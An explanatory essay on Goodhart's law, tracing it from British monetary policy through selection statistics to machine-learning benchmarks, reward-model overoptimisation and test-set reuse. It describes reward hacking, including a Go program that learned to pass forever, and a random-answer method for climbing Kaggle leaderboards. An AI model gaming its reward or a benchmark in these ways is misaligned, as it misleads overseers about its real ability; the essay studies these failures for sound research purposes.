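# How measures lose their meaning when people and machines optimise them: machine learning benchmarks and scientific publication

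## What is Goodhart's law, and where do machine learning and publishing meet it?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number can stop being good evidence once people use it to steer or reward behaviour. For example, a school whose funding depends on test scores may teach to the test, and a researcher whose job depends on how many papers they publish may split one study into three. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 and stated it, half in jest, in 1975. Most people know it in a later wording that Goodhart did not write: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

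Two fields where this matters especially are machine learning and scientific publishing. Machine learning researchers train systems to raise or lower a number, then compare the finished systems using other numbers. Scientists get jobs and funding partly based on how many papers they publish and how many citations (references in later papers) those papers receive.

### From a money equation to an adage

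In the late 1960s economists disagreed about whether anyone could predict the demand for money, meaning how much cash and bank deposits people and firms want to hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates. The Bank of England assigned Goodhart to test this on British data. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the results suggested a fairly stable relation between demand and these variables, both for narrow money (roughly cash and current accounts) and for broad money, which adds deposits that earn interest. The Bank concluded that if the relation was stable, and demand fell when interest rates rose, officials could manage the growth of money through interest rates instead of direct limits on bank lending. They dropped those limits in 1971.

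Within about two years the relation for broad money had broken down. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper by Hacche, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The forecast for broad money was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those it missed by more than twice the equation's standard error, its typical error over the years of fitting. The forecast for narrow money was much more accurate, with only two of its ten errors that large.

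The reform itself was the most likely cause. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits by paying market rates of interest, which made broad money more attractive to hold than in any of the years used to estimate the equation. Goodhart adds that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and putting the money straight back on deposit. Hacche did not rule out that the equations had been wrong all along, and critics at the time blamed loose policy. But Goodhart had noticed that equations of this kind failed in most developed countries, not just Britain, between 1972 and 1974. The equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

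That observation became a footnote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". The paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience since 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In the footnote, Goodhart made a general claim, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody leans on it to control something.

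Goodhart had watched the breakdown of a relation that officials relied on for control. Britain published its first monetary target in July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference, according to *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010). These dates do not fit the common account, repeated in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), that the law arose after central banks adopted measures of money as targets.

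The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view through his work on evaluating social programmes. Versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. In the usual version, from the mid-1970s, the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to track. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve it by failing to record complaints, which made the rate misleading. They could also let a burglar caught in the act earn a lighter sentence by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed, which undermined justice as well as the measure. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended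 on pupils' test gains taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the study of accountability. In a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin restated Goodhart's remark as a rule that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the rule its lasting wording a year later in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student. Strathern traced this way of thinking to Cambridge, where a 1792 proposal called for examiners to give every answer a numerical mark. In extracts reprinted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, she argues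 that once attainment was expressed as a number, people could set targets and aim for them.

These are three different claims. Goodhart's is about whether a relation between two quantities will hold when somebody uses one to control the other. It can fail without anyone cheating, as it did in 1972, when the banks did what the reform encouraged them to do. Campbell's is about people with something at stake in a number. It allows for degrees and includes damage to the work being measured as well as to the number. The popular version is the easiest to remember but the least exact, because it covers any measure and any target, allows for no degrees and offers no mechanism.

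Even the 1975 sentence is too strong if taken literally. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Unintended Consequences*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Governments promoted it because it was associated with less disease, and it still is. Washing removes germs whatever the washer's motive, so promoting it does not break the association. In the formal work, too, the adage is not always true, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) separates benign cases from harmful ones.

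### Measures, goals and information

Four terms make it easier to compare the two fields. A *measure* is a number that someone records and rewards, such as a test score or a citation count. The *goal* is what the measure stands in for, such as programming skill or the worth of a paper. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly people, selection or training push the measure up. *Gaming* is raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it.

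Measures differ from goals for practical reasons. Before accepting a study, a journal would like to know whether other laboratories will be able to repeat the result, but nobody knows yet. An examination has room for only so many questions. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* also points to limited time and resources, and adds that any measure that decides a competition becomes a target for the competitors. If that is right, a committee cannot stop a number from becoming a target by declaring that it is only for information when people still win or lose by it.

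A measure is *informative* if knowing it improves a prediction of the goal, or if it ranks cases in the same order as the goal. A measure can do one without the other. Suppose three AI systems score 40, 50 and 60 on a programming test and complete 20, 30 and 40 out of 100 real programming jobs. The test predicts well and ranks well. Now suppose the answers leak and every score rises by 15 points, while the systems themselves stay the same. The ranking doesn't change, but the weakest system now scores 55, so anyone who relies on the old pattern will expect it to complete 35 jobs when it completes 20. If the answers reach only that system's developer, the ranking is wrong too, because the weakest system now places above the one that scored 50. The first leak wouldn't matter to a buyer who only wants the best system, but either leak would be a problem for a buyer who needs to know whether a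 system is good enough to work unsupervised.

### Where the two fields push on numbers

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training measures the model's error on a set of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are at first mostly ordinary text, and the error measures how poorly the model predicts the next word. The goal is a useful assistant, but training uses prediction error because a computer can calculate it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a training objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. Thomas and Uminsky observe that in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, a measure is the target by definition.

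In reinforcement learning, which often follows, the model attempts a task, a *grader* (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. That includes behaviour the designers would have forbidden had they thought of it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo in which the computer player learned to pass forever when passing was allowed.

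Developers compare trained models on a *benchmark*, a set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a benchmark as a fixed sample that is valid only while scores on it correlate with the ability it was built to detect. Developers can weaken that correlation by training on public data that contains the test items, reporting results selectively, or tuning a model to please its raters.

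Pressure also comes from the people a model makes predictions about. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, study a model trained on unmanipulated data and then applied to people who can alter its inputs at some cost. In a simple case, a lender's model adds *w* points to an applicant's score for each unit of some characteristic, and faking *a* units costs the applicant *ca*²/2. The applicant gains *wa* from faking and stops at *a* = *w*/*c*, where another unit would cost more than it brings. The score is then too high by *w*²/*c*, so doubling the weight on a characteristic quadruples the error.

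In science, the pressure to optimise measures comes from careers that depend on them. A hiring committee cannot read everything that a few hundred applicants have written, and its members may not be competent to judge half of it. Counts of papers and citations are easy to collect, take the same form for every candidate, and are easy to defend to a disappointed applicant or a ministry. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on studies of the "audit society" to give much the same explanation, that institutions that must account for their decisions rely on formal indicators because outsiders can read them. Grant panels use the same numbers for the same reason. Britain went further and rated the research of whole university departments in the Research Assessment Exercise, which Strathern discussed. Journals have an interest in their own average citation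 rates, and whether they publish a result often depends on a test of statistical significance.

### Four ways for a number to lose its meaning

When a score and its goal have parted company, it matters how, because the repair for one fault does nothing for another.

Gaming is the most familiar way for a measure to lose its meaning. Thomas and Uminsky describe the essay-grading software that at least 22 American states were using when they wrote. The software grades mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and it gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish that contains enough sophisticated words. A new essay question would not fix this. Either the software has to improve or a person has to read the essays.

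Leaked answers can inflate scores even when the grader is sound. If a developer trains a model on web text that includes a benchmark's questions and solutions, the model may reproduce a solution that it could not have worked out. This is called *contamination*. The contractors in Texarkana deliberately trained children on test questions in the same way. Using new questions that nobody has seen avoids the problem.

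*Saturation* can happen without misconduct or accident. When every leading model answers 97 or 98 questions out of 100 correctly, all those answers may be honest, and the scores may correctly show that the models are good at questions of this sort. But the scores can't show which model is better, because one lucky guess or one badly worded question can reverse the order. Strathern's upper second is a case of saturation, although people mostly quote her sentence about cheating. A saturated test needs harder questions, and keeping the existing ones secret does not help.

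The last possibility is that the measure was faulty before anyone optimised it. In 2017 work that Thomas and Uminsky recount, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in a patient's medical record that best predict a later stroke. Several of the best predictors made no medical sense, among them accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy. The data recorded who had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a particular billing code, rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care. Publishing has a milder case in the h-index, a one-number summary of a researcher's citations, which its inventor recommended as easy to compute. *Building less-flawed metrics* attributes the choice largely to the availability of the data. More data of the same kind cannot fix such a fault, because the fix is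 to measure something else.

Real cases mix these. The essay software was flawed from the start because it never assessed thought. Among students who wrote honestly, though, long words and good thinking may well have gone together often enough to make the score somewhat useful, until gaming broke that link. The stroke data were misleading even without any pressure to optimise them.

New questions of the same kind and difficulty are a fair first test of what has gone wrong. A contaminated model scores lower on them. But saturated scores still cluster near the top, the essay software still gives gibberish high marks, and a stroke predictor given new patients with the same billing codes still picks out people who see their doctor often.

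## Why does selecting hard on an imperfect measure weaken it?

Using a measure to choose can make it less informative, even without leaks, cheating or design faults. Suppose a university admits the 1% of applicants with the highest exam marks. The marks may predict ability well across all applicants, but they predict it much less well among the admitted students, because those students all have high marks and differ mainly in things the exam did not capture.

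The simplest model of this treats the measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an error:

*M* = *G* + error

The error is everything else that affected the record, such as luck on the day, a lenient marker or a question the candidate happened to have revised. We assume for now that it is independent of *G*, so that able and weak candidates are equally likely to be lucky.

### A worked example

Suppose *G* and the error each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so *M* has variance 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41. The correlation between *M* and *G* is 1/√2, about 0.71. Since *G* and the error contribute equally to *M*, the best estimate of a candidate's *G* is half their *M*. True values of *G* scatter around that estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.71 at every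 value of *M*.

If we select the top 1% by *M*, everyone in the group has an *M* above 3.29, and their average *M* is 3.77. Their average *G* is half of that, about 1.9. Selecting the top 1% by *G* itself would give an average *G* of 2.67, so selecting by *M* achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

Inside the group, though, *M* has become a poor guide to *G*. The standard deviation of *M* has shrunk from 1.41 to 0.44, so differences in *M* account for a standard deviation in *G* of only 0.22. The variation in *G* that *M* doesn't explain still has a standard deviation of 0.71. The correlation between *M* and *G* is therefore 0.22/√(0.22² + 0.71²), or about 0.30.

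Selection alone, without any gaming, has lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.30. The rule "estimate *G* as half of *M*" works as well as before. Selection is also still useful, because the average *G* rises to 2.4 in the top 0.1%, even though the correlation there falls to 0.25. Someone who studied only the admitted students and found a correlation of 0.30 would be wrong to conclude that the exam was nearly worthless.

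The winners' average *M* of 3.77 also overstates their *G* by a factor of two. A developer who tests many versions of a model and reports the best score overstates its quality in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend correcting for this with a Bayesian estimate, which combines the reading with what one knows about the goal and the error. Here that means halving everybody's *M*, which removes the overstatement but doesn't change the ranking. In other cases the correction can change which option is chosen. In one of their examples, the true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the instrument adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. A reading of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a reading of −9 means +1, so the option with the lower reading is better.

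### When large errors are not rare enough

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Other kinds of error are mostly small but occasionally enormous, and they can make hard selection useless or even harmful.

Suppose 100,000 exam candidates have true marks spread evenly from 0 to 100. Their recorded marks are exact, except that a clerical error adds a random amount between 500 and 1,250 to the mark of one candidate in a thousand. Recorded and true marks correlate at 0.71, as in the first example. If the examiner selects the top 3,000 candidates by recorded mark, their average true mark is 97. In the top 200, half the candidates have wrong marks, and the average true mark falls to 75. In the top 100, every candidate has a wrong mark, and the average true mark is 50, the same as if the examiner had chosen at random. An examiner would notice a mark of 900 out of 100, but a citation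 count has no maximum that would reveal such an error.

Such errors are usually modelled with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In a power law, doubling the size of an already large error always divides its probability by the same factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top candidates depends on the tail. They define *ε* as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, so the overall correlation is 1/√(1 + *ε*²).

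With normal errors, the correlation among the selected candidates falls to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If *M* and *G* correlate at 0.99 overall, the rule of thumb is that selection can go as far as about one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation has largely gone. With power-law errors and a goal that has a maximum, the correlation turns negative roughly when the selected fraction falls to *ε*. In that case, one can safely select no fewer than the top 14% with an overall correlation of 0.99, and no fewer than the top 49% with a correlation of 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

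That last figure depends on several assumptions. The error must follow a power law and be independent of the goal, and the goal must be spread evenly over a bounded range. The rule also drops constants that vary with the exact shape of the tail. If the goal can take extreme values too, selection may have to be much harder before it does harm. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, *ε* was 1/256, but the correlation became clearly negative only when selection reached about one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme *M* is nearly always due to an extreme *G*, and the measure gets better as selection gets harder.

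With power-law errors, the correlation turns negative even though the error is unrelated to the goal. A weak candidate needs a bigger error than a strong one to get over the cut-off, and the bigger the error needed, the further power-law errors tend to exceed it. So among the candidates who get in, the weak ones tend to have the higher *M*. With normal errors, the margin shrinks as the error needed grows. With exponential errors, the margin is the same on average whatever error is needed, and the correlation settles at zero.

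The first example showed that correlation alone is not enough to judge a measure, so Majka and El-Mhamdi define their cases partly by what happens to the average *G* as selection becomes ever harder.

| Case | What happens as selection gets harder | A setting that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | *M* stays correlated with *G*, and *G* heads for its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
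| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but *G* still heads for its maximum | Normal goal and normal error |
| Weak | The average *G* stays below its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The average *G* falls towards its minimum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is lowest |

The worked example is benign, and Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that a normal goal and error remain benign even when they are correlated with each other, as long as the goal varies more than the error. The clerical slips resemble the weak case, because the average only falls back to where it started. (The earlier paper used "strong" for any negative correlation among the selected, so the two papers' labels do not match.)

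Selection does worse than a lottery only if large errors are more common among bad candidates. In the strong example, candidates with low *G* are the most likely to have huge errors, so a higher cut-off selects worse candidates. With one choice of tail, doubling the cut-off eventually divides the average *G* by four. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the average fall faster in this construction, so the heaviness of the tail alone does not determine how selection performs. Fabricated studies could be a case like this in publishing, because they can report an effect of any size. Fabrications would then make up a larger share of the papers a journal accepts as it demands larger effects.

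### Four variants of Goodhart's law

So far the chooser has only picked from existing candidates. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four variants, including cases where the chooser or somebody else intervenes.

In the regressional variant, selecting for the measure *M* also selects for its error. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a basketball team chosen on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidates will seldom be the best.

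In the extremal variant, selection picks cases so extreme that the old relation no longer holds. Wind speed changes with height in a regular way near the ground, but differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the pattern from towers and then chose the highest site available would be applying it where it fails.

The causal variant arises when someone changes a measure that predicts the goal but does not cause it. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, so umbrellas predict rain, but carrying one does not make it rain.

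The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones, in roughly that order. If so, a measure that has held up under mild optimisation may still fail under stronger optimisation, and in a way nobody has yet seen.

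*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the "regressional" one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is right about Goodhart's own sentence, which describes a regularity that collapses, whereas the regularity in the worked example survives at every level of selection. The breakdown Goodhart saw was closer to the causal variant, since the Bank of England's own reform probably caused it. The regressional variant still belongs in the discussion, because any measure with some error will overstate how good the top scorers are, however carefully it is used.

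### Paying for the part that can be measured

Even a measure with no error can also do damage if it covers only part of the goal. Economists call this the multitask problem, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper studies an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and its main example is the proposal to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

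In most of their analysis, how burdensome the work is depends only on the total effort, not on how the worker divides it. For example, an hour of drilling basic skills might tire a teacher exactly as much as an hour of discussion and writing. On a fixed salary, the teacher has no financial reason to neglect either and can divide the week in whatever way seems best for the children. A bonus for test scores makes drilling pay better, and in this simple version even a small bonus gives a teacher who cares only about pay and effort a reason to spend every hour on it.

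The scores then go up, perhaps because the children have learned more of the basic skills. But curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which are not scored, suffer. Similarly, a factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

From this, Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that how strongly an employer should reward a task depends on how well the employer can measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's time. If those are hard to measure, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good, objective measure of the first task. They offered this as an explanation of why fixed wages are so common. For example, a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word but give its staff reporters a salary.

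Their other remedy is to redesign the jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest on flatter pay. The bonus then doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and teaching basic skills may not be separable from teaching thinking. The case for the fixed wage also assumes that people will do reasonable work without a bonus. If the teacher would do nothing on a salary, paying for test scores at least produces some basic skills.

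### What happened to reward models

In machine learning, researchers can increase the optimisation pressure step by step and record what happens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment, done at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation.

Gao and colleagues studied reward models. To train an assistant on human preferences, developers first collect comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use its score as the measure when they optimise the assistant. Tracking people's actual preferences throughout optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. Its score was the "gold" reward, the *G* of the experiment. It labelled 100,000 pairs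 of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *K*, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the probabilities diverge. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. With *d* = √*K* and the gold score set to zero at the start, the results fitted two curves:

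Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Both gold-score curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The coefficient *α* describes the early gains, and *β* describes how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The best-of-*n* formula was chosen using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when the experiment was later run up to 60,000.

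The worked example explains part of this. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would be a fixed share of the proxy score and could never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and *α* to the regressional effect, and *β* mainly to the extremal effect. For an example of the extremal effect, suppose that longer answers were always better in the comparisons. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers so much longer than any in the comparisons that extra length no longer helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly attributes reward hacking to optimisation that reaches kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training.

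Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, and more comparisons generally helped too. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Developers often add a penalty on *K* to keep the model close to its starting point, but in this experiment the penalty did no more than stopping early would have.

Heavy-tailed error is one possible explanation for the fall in the gold score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed error, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original and being no more useful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. If that is typical, the most likely explanation for the fall is that the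 error is not independent of quality, for example because it grows with the length of the answer. Kwa and colleagues themselves expect the independence assumption to fail in practice.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation train the language model directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods and found the same pattern, with GPT-4 judging the answers. When they let the model move far from its starting point, it often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. But the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, hardly declined under one of the three methods.

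The 2022 experiment left open how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) answer this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a model close to the one that opened this section. The true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the developer has *N* comparisons to help find a good one. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either *K* or log *N*, whichever is smaller. Once *K* exceeds log *N*, moving further from the original model gains nothing, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are better. Even squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

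They tested the part of this law that concerns data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, and about 95 to 96% when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log *N* without the square root fit about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Gao and colleagues had worried that their gold and proxy models might be too alike, which is less of a concern in the newer study because it took them from different model families. However, it did not use human preferences or train a language model against the proxies, and it measured the height of the peak rather than the fall after it.

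### Is the slogan true?

The popular wording of Goodhart's law is false in general. In the worked example, *M* is the only target, and choosing by it raises *G* at every level of selection. Optimising a measure keeps helping when large errors are rarer than large values of the goal and do not favour bad candidates, and when selection stays within the range where somebody has checked how the measure relates to the goal. The gains must also not come at the expense of something unmeasured, and nobody with other aims should be able to manipulate the measure. A high overall correlation does not guarantee any of these conditions, since the same correlation of 0.71 accompanied steady improvement in one example and essentially random selection in the other.

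If these conditions are in doubt, one can still optimise less. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove what they call Goldilocks' law. In their model, a sufficiently capable optimiser of an imperfect measure causes a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. But however little information a measure is allowed to contain, some measure within that limit improves on present performance if the optimiser is sufficiently constrained. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one way to optimise less, which is to choose at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. With an average error of 1 point, the expected overestimate is at most 10 points for a pick from the top 10% and at most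 100 for one from the top 1%. However, it is hard to find a set to trust and to know *c*.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic, arguing that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the favourable conditions are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second claim is more convincing. Gao and colleagues could predict where the gold score would peak, but only after using a gold model to measure it in similar runs. The first claim goes further than the theorems, which show that the strong case can occur when large errors go with bad outcomes, but not how often real errors behave like that. However, the little evidence on the tails of reward models is fairly reassuring.

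Most of these models simplify optimisation by treating it as picking from a fixed set of candidates, but in practice the chosen candidate can change the conditions it was chosen for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose suggestions shift its users' tastes, and a measure that underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8, yet the algorithm that scored highest on the measure achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm.

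In the models, *G* is also a single number that somebody could in principle look up. No such number exists for how useful an assistant is or how good a scientist is, and people disagree about what one should reflect. Outside a simulation, developers can see the gold curve turn only if they keep checking progress towards the goal against new evidence that the optimisation has not used.

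## Does reusing a held-out test set wear it out?

Machine learning developers usually test a model on held-out data. They set some examples aside, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the unseen examples it gets right. The first time they use the test set, the score should be close to the model's true accuracy, which is the share it would get right among all examples from the same source. They built the model without using the test examples, so the score can be wrong only through chance in which examples were sampled, as in an unbiased opinion poll.

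For one model and *n* test items, the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2·exp(−2*ε*²*n*). With 10,000 items, the score is within 1.4 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Testing more models gives luck more chances, and at worst those chances add up. For *k* models that developers fixed before seeing any score, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give this bound:

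P(some score is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k*·exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the largest error is at most about 2.3 points with 95% confidence. With a million models, this limit rises to only 3.0 points. If nothing else affected the error, a good test set could be reused almost indefinitely.

In practice, developers look at a score, change something and test again. Their later models then depend on chance features of the test items, and the bound no longer applies. The score can keep rising while the true accuracy stays the same, which is called overfitting to the test.

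### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt show how badly reuse can wear out a test set, using an attack that needs no model. They had in mind Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle publishes the test questions without the answers, and entrants submit their predictions. Scores on part of the test appear on a public leaderboard during the competition. The rest of the test decides the final ranking, and entrants see those scores only at the end.

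Suppose a test has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, and 4,000 of them count towards the public leaderboard. An attacker submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 points. The attacker discards the sheets that scored below 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among the 500 or so that remain. Each remaining sheet has about a 50.6% chance of being right on any public question, but the majority answer is right about 61% of the time. On the other 8,000 questions, the combined sheet still scores about 50%, because the public scores gave no information about their answers.

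For 1,000 models fixed in advance and 4,000 items, the bound on the error would have been 3.6 points, but the attack gained 11. It could exceed that bound because the final sheet, though only one more submission, depended on all the earlier scores. The attacker could have kept or dropped each of 1,000 sheets, so a valid bound has to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible final sheets. The error from this attack grows as √(*k*/*n*), compared with only √(log *k*/*n*) for fixed models.

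An analyst can do the same thing by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each described by 10,000 attributes. The attributes and the labels to predict were all random noise. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and built a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

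*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a real case, a Kaggle competition on particle physics data with nearly 2,000 participants. One team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. It ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the final one.

### Two ways to ration the feedback

One remedy is to forbid adaptation by making researchers specify the whole analysis in advance. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that preregistration does this in the empirical sciences. But most of what machine learning researchers do is improve models step by step, so the theorists looked for ways to let them adapt and still trust the score.

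Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set, but can reach the held-out set only through the program. Each time the analyst wants to check a model, the program works as follows:

1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, for example 4 points, plus a little random noise.
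3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise that Thresholdout adds hides the influence of any single held-out item, so the analyst cannot tune a model to chance patterns in the set. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. Queries don't count against the limit when the training and held-out results agree, so the number of permitted queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment on pure noise data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.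 When the researchers made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires. The theorem requires about 7 million held-out items for each unit of the budget to answer 1,000 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence. The proof shows that the idea is sound, but it doesn't cover a test of ordinary size.

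Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. The organiser keeps each team's best score. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, such as 1 point, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the old score, and the team learns only that it has not improved enough. With a margin of 1 point, a score can improve at most about 100 times, so the bound for fixed models has to cover relatively few possible leaderboard histories, even for a very long series of submissions.

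The resulting error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so extra submissions add little to it. But halving the error takes about eight times as many test items, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this to between five and six times with a randomised version.

Under the random-answer attack, the Ladder's scores were only slightly too high. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rerun a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the ranking barely changed. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

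### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models to name the objects in the same ImageNet photographs. If reuse wears a test out, ImageNet should have been a clear case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the test. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period, and had paid workers check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

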